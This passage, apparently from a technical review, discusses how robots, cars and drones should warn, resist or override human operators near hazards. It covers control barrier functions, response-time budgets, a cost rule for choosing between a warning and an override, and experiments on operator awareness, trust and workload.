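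People who favour soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived toward the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load that a hard limit on an airliner typically allows. The pull-out damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. The case also supports hard limits, since a hard limit on bank might have prevented the roll.

*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a Japanese pre-crash system for cars that intervened in steps. It tightened the seat belt and sounded a warning, then braked if the driver was late to respond. At the time, Japanese regulators allowed such braking only to soften a crash, because they feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could prevent crashes. The automatic braking now in most new cars can avoid a crash altogether.

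### Limiting a command by degrees

A machine can also intervene gradually, with no distinct steps. The usual mathematical tool is a *control barrier function*, written *h*, which measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The rule is that the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to what remains of it:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The constant *α* sets how fast the machine may use up its margin. In each cycle, the computer chooses the command *u* that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the operator's command *u*ₒ, as measured by |*u* − *u*ₒ|². If the operator's command already satisfies the inequality, it goes through unchanged.

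For a robot driving straight at a trench, the margin is the distance to the edge minus a stand-off that the designer wants to keep. The margin shrinks at exactly the robot's speed, so the rule becomes

speed ≤ *α*(distance − stand-off).

With *α* = 1 per second and a stand-off of 1 m, the cap is 2 m/s at 3 m from the edge and 1 m/s at 2 m. If the operator holds the stick fully forward from 3 m, the robot is 1.74 m from the edge after one second, 1.27 m after two and 1.10 m after three. It creeps toward the stand-off but never crosses it. This avoids the jerky stopping and starting that a simple switch can cause.

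*α* has to suit the brakes. To follow the cap, the robot must slow down at a rate of *α* times its speed. At 2 m/s and *α* = 1, that is 2 m/s², the most this robot can manage. With *α* = 2, it could keep its full speed until 2 m from the edge, but it would then have to brake at 4 m/s² and would exceed the limit. With *α* = 0.5, the limit would start to slow it at 5 m, where the operator may have good reasons to drive fast. The formula also treats speed changes as instant, but this robot takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, which uses up about 0.4 m of the stand-off.

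When the robot approaches the edge at an angle, the rule restricts only the part of its motion that points toward the trench. The robot keeps its speed along the edge, and its path bends until it runs parallel to the edge. It can therefore keep working near a hazard where an immediate override would stop it. But the operator sees the robot drift off the course she set. The rule for this graded intervention includes no signal to her, so the designer has to add a display or force feedback in the control stick.

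Blending takes a weighted average of the operator's command and the robot's. If the operator's share is *w*, the robot carries out *w* × (her command) + (1 − *w*) × (its own). Tabassum and Bai note that designers can set this share to 0 or 1, which gives one side full control, or let it change with the situation. An average can be worse than either command. If she steers left around a post and the robot steers right, equal shares send it straight into the post. A barrier function avoids this problem as long as its model is right, because it tests the command that goes to the motors.

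### How early a warning has to come

The robot needs 1.4 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the operator has to stop it, the robot also travels 3.0 m during her 1.5-second response time and 0.6 m during the 0.3-second round-trip signal delay. The warning must therefore come when the trench is at least 5.0 m away.

If the trench is less than 5.0 m away when the sensor first detects it, the operator cannot be expected to stop in time, and an override is the only intervention left. A warning can still tell her what the robot is doing, but it doesn't give her a choice. Between 5.0 m and 1.4 m, the robot can delay the override in case she has already seen the danger and is about to brake.

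The same sum gives a speed limit for a robot with a short-range sensor. If the sensor reaches only 3 m, and the operator's response, the link and the brakes together take 2.0 seconds before the robot slows, the highest speed at which a warning is useful satisfies *v*²/4 + 2.0*v* = 3, which gives about 1.3 m/s. A designer who wants operators to have time to respond must either use a longer-range sensor or accept a slower robot.

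The 1.5 seconds is the least certain number in the budget. In the study by Muslim and Itoh, 42 people in a driving simulator had to brake after breaking off an overtaking manoeuvre. Without assistance, they braked an average of 1.63 seconds after they first steered to evade, with individual averages from 0.91 to 2.89 seconds. By the fourth weekly session, with an assistance system and training, the average was 0.67 seconds. For the robot at the trench, a response time of 0.67 seconds would allow a warning at 3.3 m, while 2.89 seconds would require one at 7.8 m. A budget based on the average would give roughly half the operators too little time. The drivers in the study also knew that hazards were coming and met the same kinds repeatedly.

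An operator who is doing something else needs far longer. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. Survey estimates for merchant ships are in minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls. At 2 m/s, a 20-second response would require a warning 42 m before the trench. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain part of the delay for people who manage several robots. An operator who turns back to a robot must first work out its state, and its performance may keep falling during this *switching interval*.

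A question takes longer than a warning, since the operator has to read it, judge it and answer. If that takes four seconds, the robot at the trench would have to ask at 10 m. The robot also needs a default action in case no answer comes. Stopping is the obvious default for a ground robot, but it means that an unanswered question leads to a delayed override.

In a prototype that Christensen and colleagues built for ships that navigate themselves, the ship acts first and the operator can then take over. A draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires such a ship to enter a predefined fallback state when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and to notify the operator, who must be able to take control at once. In the prototype, an AI model that interprets camera images either chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths already checked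 as being on open water or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can end the manoeuvre with a joystick. The ship has no human command to override, but the same sequence would suit a remote robot, which could make a small, reversible move first and consult the operator in the time this gains.

### When to skip the warning

Suppose the trench is far enough away for a warning to work. The choice between warning and overriding then comes down to expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *q* the probability that the operator fails to respond in time, and *H* the harm if she does. Relying on a warning has an expected cost of *pqH*. An override avoids that harm but costs *F* if it was needless, and in every case it costs *K* in confusion, frustration and lost awareness on the operator's side. The machine should therefore override at once if

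*p*·*q*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*F* + *K*.

If *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.05, *H* = 100 and *F* = 4, in any common unit, the left side is 2.5. With *K* = 0 the right side is 2, so the robot should override. With *K* = 1 it is 3, so the robot should warn. A loss to the operator one hundredth the size of the harm is therefore enough to reverse the decision. A designer who counts only damage and delay sets *K* to zero without noticing, and will choose the override too often.

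Under the same rule, *K* hardly matters close to the edge. At 1.4 m, no operator can respond in time, so *q* is 1, the left side is 50, and no plausible *K* would justify a mere warning. Applying the rule afresh in every cycle is enough to produce a graded intervention, with a warning at a distance and an override at the last point where one still works.

The rule makes several assumptions:

- The override always prevents the harm and never causes any, which was untrue of MCAS.
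- An operator who responds in time always does the right thing.
- A warning costs nothing. If each one costs *W*, then *W* belongs on the left side, and a system that warns constantly loses some of its advantage.
- The harm to a robot and the confusion of a person fit on one scale.
- Each event stands alone, so today's override or warning doesn't change how the operator responds tomorrow.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people adapt to whatever a machine does repeatedly.

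The closest published analysis to this rule leaves out the disadvantages of intervening. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warnings with automatic braking for a driver who fails to brake. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, the computer recognises that the driver is not braking, and the driver responds. Automatic braking needs only the first two. If the computer gets both right 95% of the time and drivers respond to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 76% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 95%. On this measure, automatic braking can never do worse than warnings, whatever the percentages.

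Both designs depend on the same danger test, so they also go wrong equally often, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting for more sensor data reduces such errors but hurts warnings more than automatic action, because the driver still needs time to react. A more accurate danger test may therefore leave the operator too little time to respond.

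They also find one advantage of resistance over warnings. If a car's computer wrongly predicts a lane change and stiffens the wheel, a driver who wasn't going to turn won't feel it, whereas she would have heard a warning tone.

### What drivers did with warnings, stiff wheels and locked wheels

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh, at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, have spent years testing these options in driving simulators. In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (2006), they had ten students drive on a simulated motorway at about 80 km/h. To weaken their awareness of the traffic, the students did mental arithmetic aloud every three seconds. Each student drove without help, with a spoken warning, and with automatic action.

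In one scenario, the driver's lane was closed ahead and a faster car was in the blind spot when the driver wanted to change lanes. Drivers hit that car in 13 of 20 cases without help, once with the warning, and three times with a hard override that cancelled their steering and kept them in their lane. They rated the two systems as equally effective but found the override significantly less acceptable. In another scenario, a car cut in and braked hard. There were seven collisions in 20 cases without help, two with the warning and none with automatic braking, and drivers accepted the braking as readily as the warning.

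The study tested only ten students, and all of them drove without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The difference in acceptance is still informative because the same people judged both kinds of automatic action. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want. The steering system is the closer match to an override as defined here because it cancelled something drivers were doing, while the braking system stepped in when they had not yet acted.

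Surprise may be the better explanation. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) concluded that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. Drivers also sometimes accept hard steering limits. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) compared a warning, a stiffer wheel and a hard override. The override prevented more collisions than the stiffer wheel, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two.

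One weakness of the stiff wheel is that drivers must guess what it means. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports a test with four lane-change situations. In the most dangerous one, all ten unaided drivers crashed, compared with four of the ten who had a warning and none of those with the stiff wheel. Across all four situations, there were 18 crashes in 40 cases without help, four with the warning and two with the stiff wheel. One driver who crashed despite the stiff wheel apparently thought it had stiffened because of a car visible in the mirror, when the danger was another car in the blind spot. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) conclude in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that a driver's wrong reasoning can defeat a soft limit. Similarly, an operator who feels the stick stiffen near a trench could think the cause is a visible rock beside it.

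A later experiment by Muslim and Itoh, reported in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, added a system that adapted its response to the hazard. They divided 40 drivers into four groups of ten, each of which met four dangerous lane changes. The adaptive system sounded a warning and stiffened the wheel by different amounts when the driver had some chance of seeing the other car, and took over the steering only when that car was in the blind spot.

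| System | Collisions in 40 cases |
|---|---|
| No help | 27 |
| Stiff wheel | 10 |
| Adaptive system | 5 |
| Hard override | 0 |

The hard override was best at preventing collisions, but drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more. With ten drivers in each group, the difference between five collisions and none could easily change in a repeat, but the ranking fits Inagaki and Sheridan's model, in which every chance for the operator to decide is also a chance to decide wrongly. The adaptive design follows a sensible principle, overriding the operator where she lacks the information to judge and resisting her commands where she has it. Under this principle, the system would override her at the trench, which is hidden by its near edge, and stiffen the stick for a log in plain view.

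The hard override lost its advantage over the stiff wheel when the systems could not detect every hazard. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the hazards included cars outside the systems' detection range. Drivers had 39 collisions in 96 cases with the stiff wheel and 43 with the hard override. Many drivers had overestimated what the systems could detect.

### What grading demands of the operator

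Graded interventions give the operator more to interpret. In the month-long study by Muslim and Itoh, drivers used the adaptive system once a week after a first session without it. Collisions fell from 77 in 168 dangerous manoeuvres in the first session to 26 in the second, eight in the third and none in the fourth. Before using the system in the second session, drivers had read a two-page manual and practised twice, yet they turned the wheel further during dangerous manoeuvres than they had without the system. The researchers attribute this to a poor understanding of the system. After more explanation and practice, drivers turned the wheel less and more steadily.

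Sixteen of the 26 collisions in the second session involved a car that was approaching fast from behind but looked far enough away. The steering wheel was stiffest in these cases, but drivers who trusted their own eyes could push through the resistance, and many evidently did. Another nine collisions happened in the blind spot, where the system controlled the steering but the driver still controlled the speed. The study had no group that kept driving without training, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of meeting the same hazards every week. It does show that a graded system may need hours of practice before it works as intended. An immediate override requires less skill at the moment of danger, although the operator still has to make sense of it afterwards.

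Warnings can also change how people watch for danger. Itoh reports a comparison of two collision alarms, one early and one set to each driver's usual braking point. When the car ahead braked hardest, distracted drivers hit it in ten of 200 cases without an alarm, three with the personal alarm and none with the early one. But the early alarm seems to have taught drivers to brake when they heard it instead of when the road looked dangerous. In a related experiment, drivers used to early alarms braked significantly late when the alarm failed. The personal alarm changed drivers' habits little. So giving operators more time to respond can reduce their own vigilance, and the simple rule for choosing between warning and override does not include this effect.

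Operators may also ignore a warning, and every additional step uses up distance in which the machine could have acted. These objections are strongest when time is short and the operator is busy, and weaker when the operator has several seconds and knows something the machine doesn't. Experiments with robots have begun to show whether asking operators for consent measurably benefits them.

### Who has the last word

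Some designers leave out the steps and ask how a machine should behave if it can only obey or refuse. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game between a *leader*, such as the handler of a guide dog, and a *follower*, such as the dog. The leader proposes an action and can recognise actions that reach the goal, but can't tell harmful actions from merely unhelpful ones. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. If it obeys, the action happens, and if it disobeys, nothing changes.

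The leader scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. In a one-step game, the follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey all others, and the leader's is to propose an action that reaches the goal, if there is one. Hornig and Mirsky extend the argument step by step to longer games and conclude that, if both play their best, the pair reaches the goal whenever a safe path exists.

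Longer games can contain a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads back into the set. For example, the robot may be on a patch of ground with trenches on all sides. The operator keeps trying to leave, and the robot keeps blocking her and earns a point each time under the scoring rule, so it stays safe but makes no progress. A follower that earns points for every block has a reason to steer into such a trap. The leader avoids this by insisting on actions that lead to the goal.

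The game is a simple starting point for training software, but it leaves out most of what makes overrides difficult. The follower is never wrong, the surroundings do not change, and a refusal never confuses or frustrates the leader. In the earlier rule's terms, *p* is always 0 or 1 and *K* is 0, so an immediate override is right every time the danger is real. Unlike the operator at the trench, the leader also never mistakes a harmful action for one that reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems are faulty and real streets change, and they suggest adding responses other than obeying and refusing.

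The follower in this game makes the final decision. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine which refuses a command must give reasons, and that it is irresponsible to always deny people the final decision, because machines are sometimes wrong. A person who insists on the command would have to show the authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

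In Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, a user's right to overrule a refusal depends on who is at risk. The user may overrule a refusal that protects only the user, as when a surgeon judges a risky procedure necessary. Nobody may overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because the bystanders have not agreed to the risk. If only the machine is in danger, the user may overrule it in an emergency. The scheme is not fully settled, because they also say that the handler of a robot guide dog at a crossing should have no power to force it into the road, although the handler is the person most obviously in danger.

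Inagaki and Sheridan take the opposing view, that a machine should take control when the human has no time to act, preferably with a way for the human to take it back. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and many engineers hold that a human must always have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that a person who has no time to act has authority in name only, and that it makes little sense to blame someone for an accident they had no chance to prevent.

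The operator's ability to override an intervention matters because the machine may detect only part of the situation. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), says that a hard limit, which the operator cannot override, works well if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be free of error. He then imagines a petrol tanker ahead that brakes too suddenly for the driver behind to stop. If a system locks the steering because there is a car in the next lane, the driver cannot avoid the tanker, even though scraping the side of that car may be much better than hitting the tanker.

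A slow ground robot can stop before explaining why, because the time budget no longer applies once it is standing still. It can then show the operator the range reading that made it stop and leave the final decision to her.

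## Situation awareness after an override

When an override comes without an explanation, the operator has to work out why the robot stopped. For the woman at the trench, the cause could be a safety stop, a fault or a lost radio link, and each calls for a different response. She can't tell which it is from the obvious test, pushing forward again, because the robot would stay where it is in all three cases. She would learn more by trying reverse, since a robot that backs away has working motors and a working link. But she has little reason to try it while she believes the way ahead is clear.

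### From surprise to an out-of-date picture

When a robot does something the operator did not command, she first has to notice that its motion no longer follows the stick. Sometimes she has no time to do more. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, published an account by a drone pilot who lost track of the distance from the launch point during a test flight. At a preset limit, the drone climbed to five metres, turned for home and hit some trees within seconds, before the pilot could take back control.

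If there is time, the operator next has to work out the cause. People interpret a situation through a "frame", a working explanation that shapes what they expect. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes surprise as a mismatch between the frame and what happens. Replacing the frame takes deliberate effort, and stress makes people more likely to settle on a familiar one that only partly fits. For example, an operator whose link dropped twice that morning will probably blame the link again.

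While the operator tries to understand the override, her attention narrows to the part of the screen where she expects the answer, usually the camera picture. She stops checking the battery, the map and any other robot she is supervising. At first she only misses changes in them, but as the values she remembers go out of date, she also becomes less able to predict what will happen next. Her reasoning may be sound, but it relies on information that is half a minute old.

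After an override, control may return to the operator before she has regained situation awareness. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a bad handover on one of the team's own test flights. A drone crossed its geofence, the virtual boundary of its permitted area. The pilot had set no response for that event, and the drone switched to a mode that follows the pilot's sticks. The throttle had been slightly above neutral since the start of the flight, so the drone climbed to 734 feet, well above the legal limit of 400. The pilot lost track of its course and reacted late. This was not an override, but an override can also end with an old stick position suddenly becoming a command.

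The evidence for this chain is uneven, and a recent experiment casts some doubt on the idea that surprise uses up mental capacity. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios in a moving simulator, with events including an engine failure, a false stall warning and cargo that broke loose. The pilots also heard a series of numbers and clicked a button to classify each as odd or even. Pilots who reported more startle, the abrupt bodily reaction to a sudden threat, responded more slowly, but surprise, the failure of an expectation, had no significant association with response speed.

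A robot that stops silently surprises its operator more than it startles them, so on this evidence the stop alone might do little harm. But these pilots kept control of the aircraft throughout, and in several scenarios they could keep flying without finding the cause. An operator whose commands no longer work has a stronger reason to keep looking for the cause.

### The robot that turned for home

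*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in Toulouse in which a robot overrode its operator. Thirteen French defence staff with experience of operating robots each sat in a closed room and drove a real ground vehicle outdoors. They had to bring its camera within 1.5 metres of a metal target and compare the short messages on the front and back. During this task, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took over and headed back to base by the shortest route. Operators could regain control by moving the joystick, but they lost it again when they released the joystick.

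Three things changed on the screen when the robot took over. The battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot was driving itself, and the mission stage changed to "Back to base". The experimenters had explained these changes in advance and told the operators to let the robot return at once when this happened. They had also had the operators practise this and checked that they understood.

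Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept driving toward the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had not noticed any of the three changes in the 50 seconds available. The other four quickly noticed the low battery and let the robot go.

The eye-tracking data support what the nine said. None of them looked at the battery display during the conflict, whereas all four of the others did. The nine spent 95.4% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82.1% for the other four. Over 50 seconds, that left them about two seconds to look at everything else, while the other four had about nine seconds. They looked at an average of 3.1 areas of the screen, compared with 7.8 for the other four, and their heart rates averaged 16.8 beats per minute above the resting level, compared with 3.2.

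The nine who missed the alerts already differed from the four before the battery event. The four had looked around the screen more from the start, and their heart rates had been lower while they searched for the target and began to inspect it. The nine may therefore have missed the alerts because their attention was already narrow before the conflict. Once the conflict began, their heart rates rose and their gaze moved around less, but their focus on the video had been increasing throughout the mission, and no comparison group inspected the target without a battery event. The experiment shows that trained operators can miss the explanation for an override while it is on their screen, but not how much of the narrowing the override caused.

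Dehais and colleagues also offer commitment as an explanation. The longer and harder people have worked toward a goal, the harder it is to drop, and the robot turned for home just as the operators were about to reach their goal. An override that interrupts the most important part of a task is likely to meet the most resistance, even when the operator agreed to the rule beforehand.

### Putting the explanation where the operator is looking

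If operators ignore the alerts, adding more may not help. In a second experiment with the same robot and scenario, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, interrupted the video instead. They randomly assigned 12 of 23 people to receive only the three alerts. For the other 11, the robot stopped and the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced the video for three seconds and stayed over it for three more once it returned.

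| After the low-battery event | Alerts only (12 people) | Interrupted video (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot return | 4 | 10 |
| Average heart rate above rest, beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Viewing time spent on the video | 91.1% | 60.1% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |

All 11 people whose video was interrupted noticed the low battery and understood what the robot was doing. The one who kept driving disagreed with the robot, believing there was enough power left to finish. A designer who counts only how often people comply could not tell such disagreement from a lack of awareness. When the video vanished, nine of the 11 looked elsewhere within a second: five at the battery gauge, three at the mission stage and one at the map.

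If the interruption made no difference, a gap as large as 10 out of 11 against 4 out of 12 would arise in only about one in a hundred such experiments. It is less clear which part of the treatment worked, because the second group got a stopped robot, a blank screen and an explanation together. A plain message over the running video might have worked as well. Dehais and colleagues recruited from the same institute for both experiments, so some people may have taken part in both, and the results do not independently confirm each other.

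Blanking the video also stops the operator from seeing where the machine is going. Dehais and colleagues would use it only in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed. Blanking is easier to justify for a ground robot that has stopped than for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

### Tug-of-war

In the Toulouse experiments, operators who grabbed the joystick regained control of the robot, but it rolled away again when they let go. Dehais and colleagues call this "oscillating" behaviour, in which human and machine each try to override the other. Besides being surprised by the override, the operator can no longer tell from the robot's motion what her own commands are doing, because two sources of commands are moving it. If she steers left and the robot drifts right, the cause could be the machine's commands, the ground or a fault.

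Chambers and colleagues found a more violent case while testing search-and-rescue drones. In their tests, a pilot does something awkward at a bad moment, such as changing the flight mode during take-off, to see how the drone responds. They ran 700 simulated flights with software in the pilot's place, then had two team members repeat 29 of them by hand in the simulator. Nineteen of the 29 showed problems. In three of the tests, the pilot pressed the switch meant to stop the motors in an emergency. The drone landed immediately in one test and flew back to its launch point in another. In the third, the onboard autopilot worked against the pilot's command and the drone crashed.

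The autopilot had not registered that a human had stepped in. Chambers and colleagues compare the result with the pilots' struggle against MCAS in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The team deliberately looked for troublesome cases, so the number of failures doesn't indicate how common they are in ordinary flying. But the same switch produced three different responses, so even an attentive pilot could not have predicted what it would do, and these pilots were colleagues of the people who built the system.

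Some of these conflicts can be found by analyzing a model of the interaction. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais model the human and the machine as a Petri net, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. A conflict tends to show up as a deadlock, a state from which neither side can move on. They tried the method on two real cases of pilots surprised by automation.

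Another approach, unlike a simple override, is to estimate what the operator is trying to do and make the machine less ready to take over when she probably has a reason for her actions. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), the operator and a control program could each switch a ground robot between manual and autonomous driving and undo the other's switch. The program switched only when the robot was making poor progress toward its goal and was not reversing, because a driver who is reversing is probably already getting out of trouble. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) added information about the operator's state and intentions. In a simulated disaster, the newer version had fewer conflicts over control and fewer collisions than the earlier one.

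The 2019 design also used an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice to announce every switch the program made. The alarm copied the sound of an aircraft engine-failure warning. Such an alarm is hard to miss, but if Chen and colleagues are right about startle, it may also slow the operator just when she needs to understand the spoken message.

### When the operator knows the plan

Surprise is not the only problem with a takeover, which can cause trouble even when it follows a plan the operator knows. Small, Lee and Mann (2018) built such a system in *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*. Twenty people used a mobile robot with an arm to close four valves in a set order. In one mode, the plan divided the work on each valve into steps and assigned each step to the human, the software or both. The operator chose waypoints for the drive, then lined the robot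 up with the valve while the software highlighted it in the video. As soon as the software detected the valve, it counted the alignment step as complete and took over to close the valve.

Operators found the takeover very frustrating because it often came before they were happy with the robot's position. They were then locked out and had to watch the arm struggle from a poor starting point. Some hid the valve from the robot's camera until they were satisfied with where the robot was.

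The operators who hid the valve must have known what triggers the takeover, so they understood the system rather well. But the plan could not tell them when the takeover would come, and it gave them no way to delay it. Small and colleagues ask whether automatic changes could catch operators unaware, but they did not measure awareness, so their experiment does not answer the question. It does show that advance notice alone is not enough. They suggest letting the operator report when she is ready, so that the takeover would happen with her agreement.

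The same experiment also tested giving the operator information without any takeover. In this mode, the operator did all the driving and arm work, while the software tracked progress and showed when a valve was closed. Attempts took 180 seconds on average, compared with 236 seconds under plain manual control, where people kept testing the valve until they were sure it was closed. One of the 80 attempts with tracking failed, and none failed under plain manual control. Attempts with planned takeovers averaged 174 seconds, but 15% of them failed, many because the robot lost its place on the map. More than half the participants liked manual control with tracking best.

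### What an override can teach

An override can plausibly improve the operator's awareness. The operator at the trench had a false picture of the situation before the robot intervened, so if the stop leads her to discover the hole, she knows more than she did. In the second Toulouse experiment, everyone whose video was interrupted learned about the battery, while eight of the 12 others never did. An override can therefore make the operator more aware of one hazard while she loses track of the rest of the mission. To test awareness fairly, SAGAT questions after a stop should cover the battery as well as the trench.

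To learn anything from the override, the operator needs to know why it happened, what the machine is doing now, and when and how she will regain control. These correspond roughly to understanding, perception and foresight. At the trench, the message could be: "Stopped. No ground detected 40 cm ahead. Reverse works now. Centre the stick to drive forward." "No ground detected" is better than "hole" because a puddle produces the same reading, and the operator may be able to recognise a puddle on the video. Without the message's last two sentences, she would have to find out by trial and error which commands still work.

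The best summary of the evidence on such messages is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which reviews 17 experiments on transparency, meaning displays that show what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness. It improved in some, stayed the same in others, and declined in none.

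In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, awareness improved when the system reported what equipment had failed and why, but not when it reported only what had failed. The operators rated their own awareness, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence. In another study, awareness also improved when a drone reported which functions needed manual control and which it could still perform itself. An operator needs similar information when control returns.

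More explanation does not always improve situation awareness. When one robot announced that it saw an obstacle and was turning away, adding that it did so to avoid a collision made no difference, presumably because people could work that out.

Transparency takes up some of the operator's attention, but workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, which suggests that they had more to take in. In the other, the extra reading seems to have raised the workload. The clearest harm appeared in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, which put information about an automated plant start-up on separate displays. Awareness did not improve, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant itself. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the new displays drew attention away from the process.

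None of these experiments was mainly about overrides. People judged a machine's proposals, supervised the machine or watched it, and in 12 of the 17 studies they were not experts in the task. An operator who has just lost control has less time to read and may be under more stress, so the demand on attention could be higher.

A machine can also give the operator some of the information before it has to act, so that there is less to take in at once. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock search for disaster victims. Operators could drive the robot themselves or let it follow a route while they worked on a second task. In one of two runs, the screen showed scores for radiation, sensor noise and signs of human activity, and a sound played when any score rose. With the scores, the 14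 people in the analysis responded faster when they needed to change the driving mode. They also had more trust in their understanding of the situation, though they did not find significantly more victims. The study did not measure whether that understanding was accurate.

For the robot at the trench, a similar score could rise as the range readings became patchy near the edge. The operator would then know before the robot stopped that the ground ahead was uncertain, and the message on her video could be shorter.

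## Workload, frustration and the sense of control

An override removes some work for the operator and adds some. If she is driving a robot toward a trench, she doesn't have to spot the edge, judge the distance and brake at a busy moment. Once the robot has stopped, though, she has to find out why, plan another route and perhaps struggle with controls that don't respond. Even if a message explains the stop, reading it takes effort.

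An override therefore moves the operator's work from before the danger to after it, which suits the operator of a stationary robot better than the pilot of an aircraft in flight. A graded intervention spreads the work over a longer period. An operator who responds to a warning in time has no override to diagnose, but she has to deal with every warning, including false alarms.

### Which effect is larger

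Whether overrides reduce the operator's workload depends on how often they happen and how long each one takes to deal with. Suppose that watching for edges takes a tenth of her attention, or 360 seconds an hour, and that a robot that stops by itself frees her from this. If she spends 20 seconds diagnosing and replanning after each override, the robot reduces her work as long as it overrides her fewer than 18 times an hour. If a clear message cuts the 20 seconds to five, the limit rises to 72. The real limits would be lower, since she would be unwise to stop watching altogether.

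How clearly the operator understands the cause of an override also affects which design takes more of her time. Suppose the graded design prompts her twice for every override the immediate design would make, because it reacts to dangers further away. Each prompt takes three seconds, and one in five of the overrides still happens. If an override takes 20 seconds of her time, the graded design takes 2 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 seconds, half as long as the immediate design. If a good explanation reduces the time per override to five seconds, the graded design takes 2 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 7 seconds, compared with five for the immediate design.

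These sums weight every second equally, but a prompt helps only if the operator has time to answer it. An immediate override should burden her least when overrides are rare, she has no spare time beforehand and the cause is obvious. Prompts make more sense when she has spare time and would struggle to work out afterwards why the machine overrode her.

An average workload score can hide differences in frustration. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) compared a virtual-reality controller with a 3D mouse for pushing objects with a remote robot. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, but physical demand was higher with the controller and frustration was higher with the mouse. Mission results can also hide workload, since people can maintain them by working harder.

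### Pushing back

An operator who disagrees with an override may resist it. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) describes this problem in automatic emergency steering. If the steering wheel stays connected, the driver's force can disturb the manoeuvre. Disconnecting the wheel prevents this, but the driver may then be unable to avoid a collision if the system activates falsely. On a remote robot, the stick usually has no mechanical link to the wheels, so pushing it harder during an override has no effect.

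Gentler interventions can be tiring in other ways. In preliminary tests for *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018), a lane-keeping system that steered strongly made the wheel heavy and moved the car sideways abruptly. With weak steering, the car left its lane. When the system reacted to very small deviations, the wheel vibrated. Correcting early to avoid a late, forceful correction may therefore irritate the driver constantly.

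Resistance can also lower workload if it gives the operator useful information. *TriPilot-FF* (2026) describes a mobile robot with a drive pedal that stiffens near obstacles. Fourteen people, 11 of them novices, reported the lowest workload in every task when they had the full interface, and removing the obstacle feedback raised workload in transport tasks. The operator could still push through the resistance, so this is evidence for a graded cue near danger.

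Extra cues do not necessarily increase an operator's workload. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones for hazards. Touch cues, with or without a visual display, raised their self-rated situation awareness compared with the visual display alone, and did not increase workload. However, these people were supervising, and a cue that requires a response could increase workload more.

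### The sense of agency

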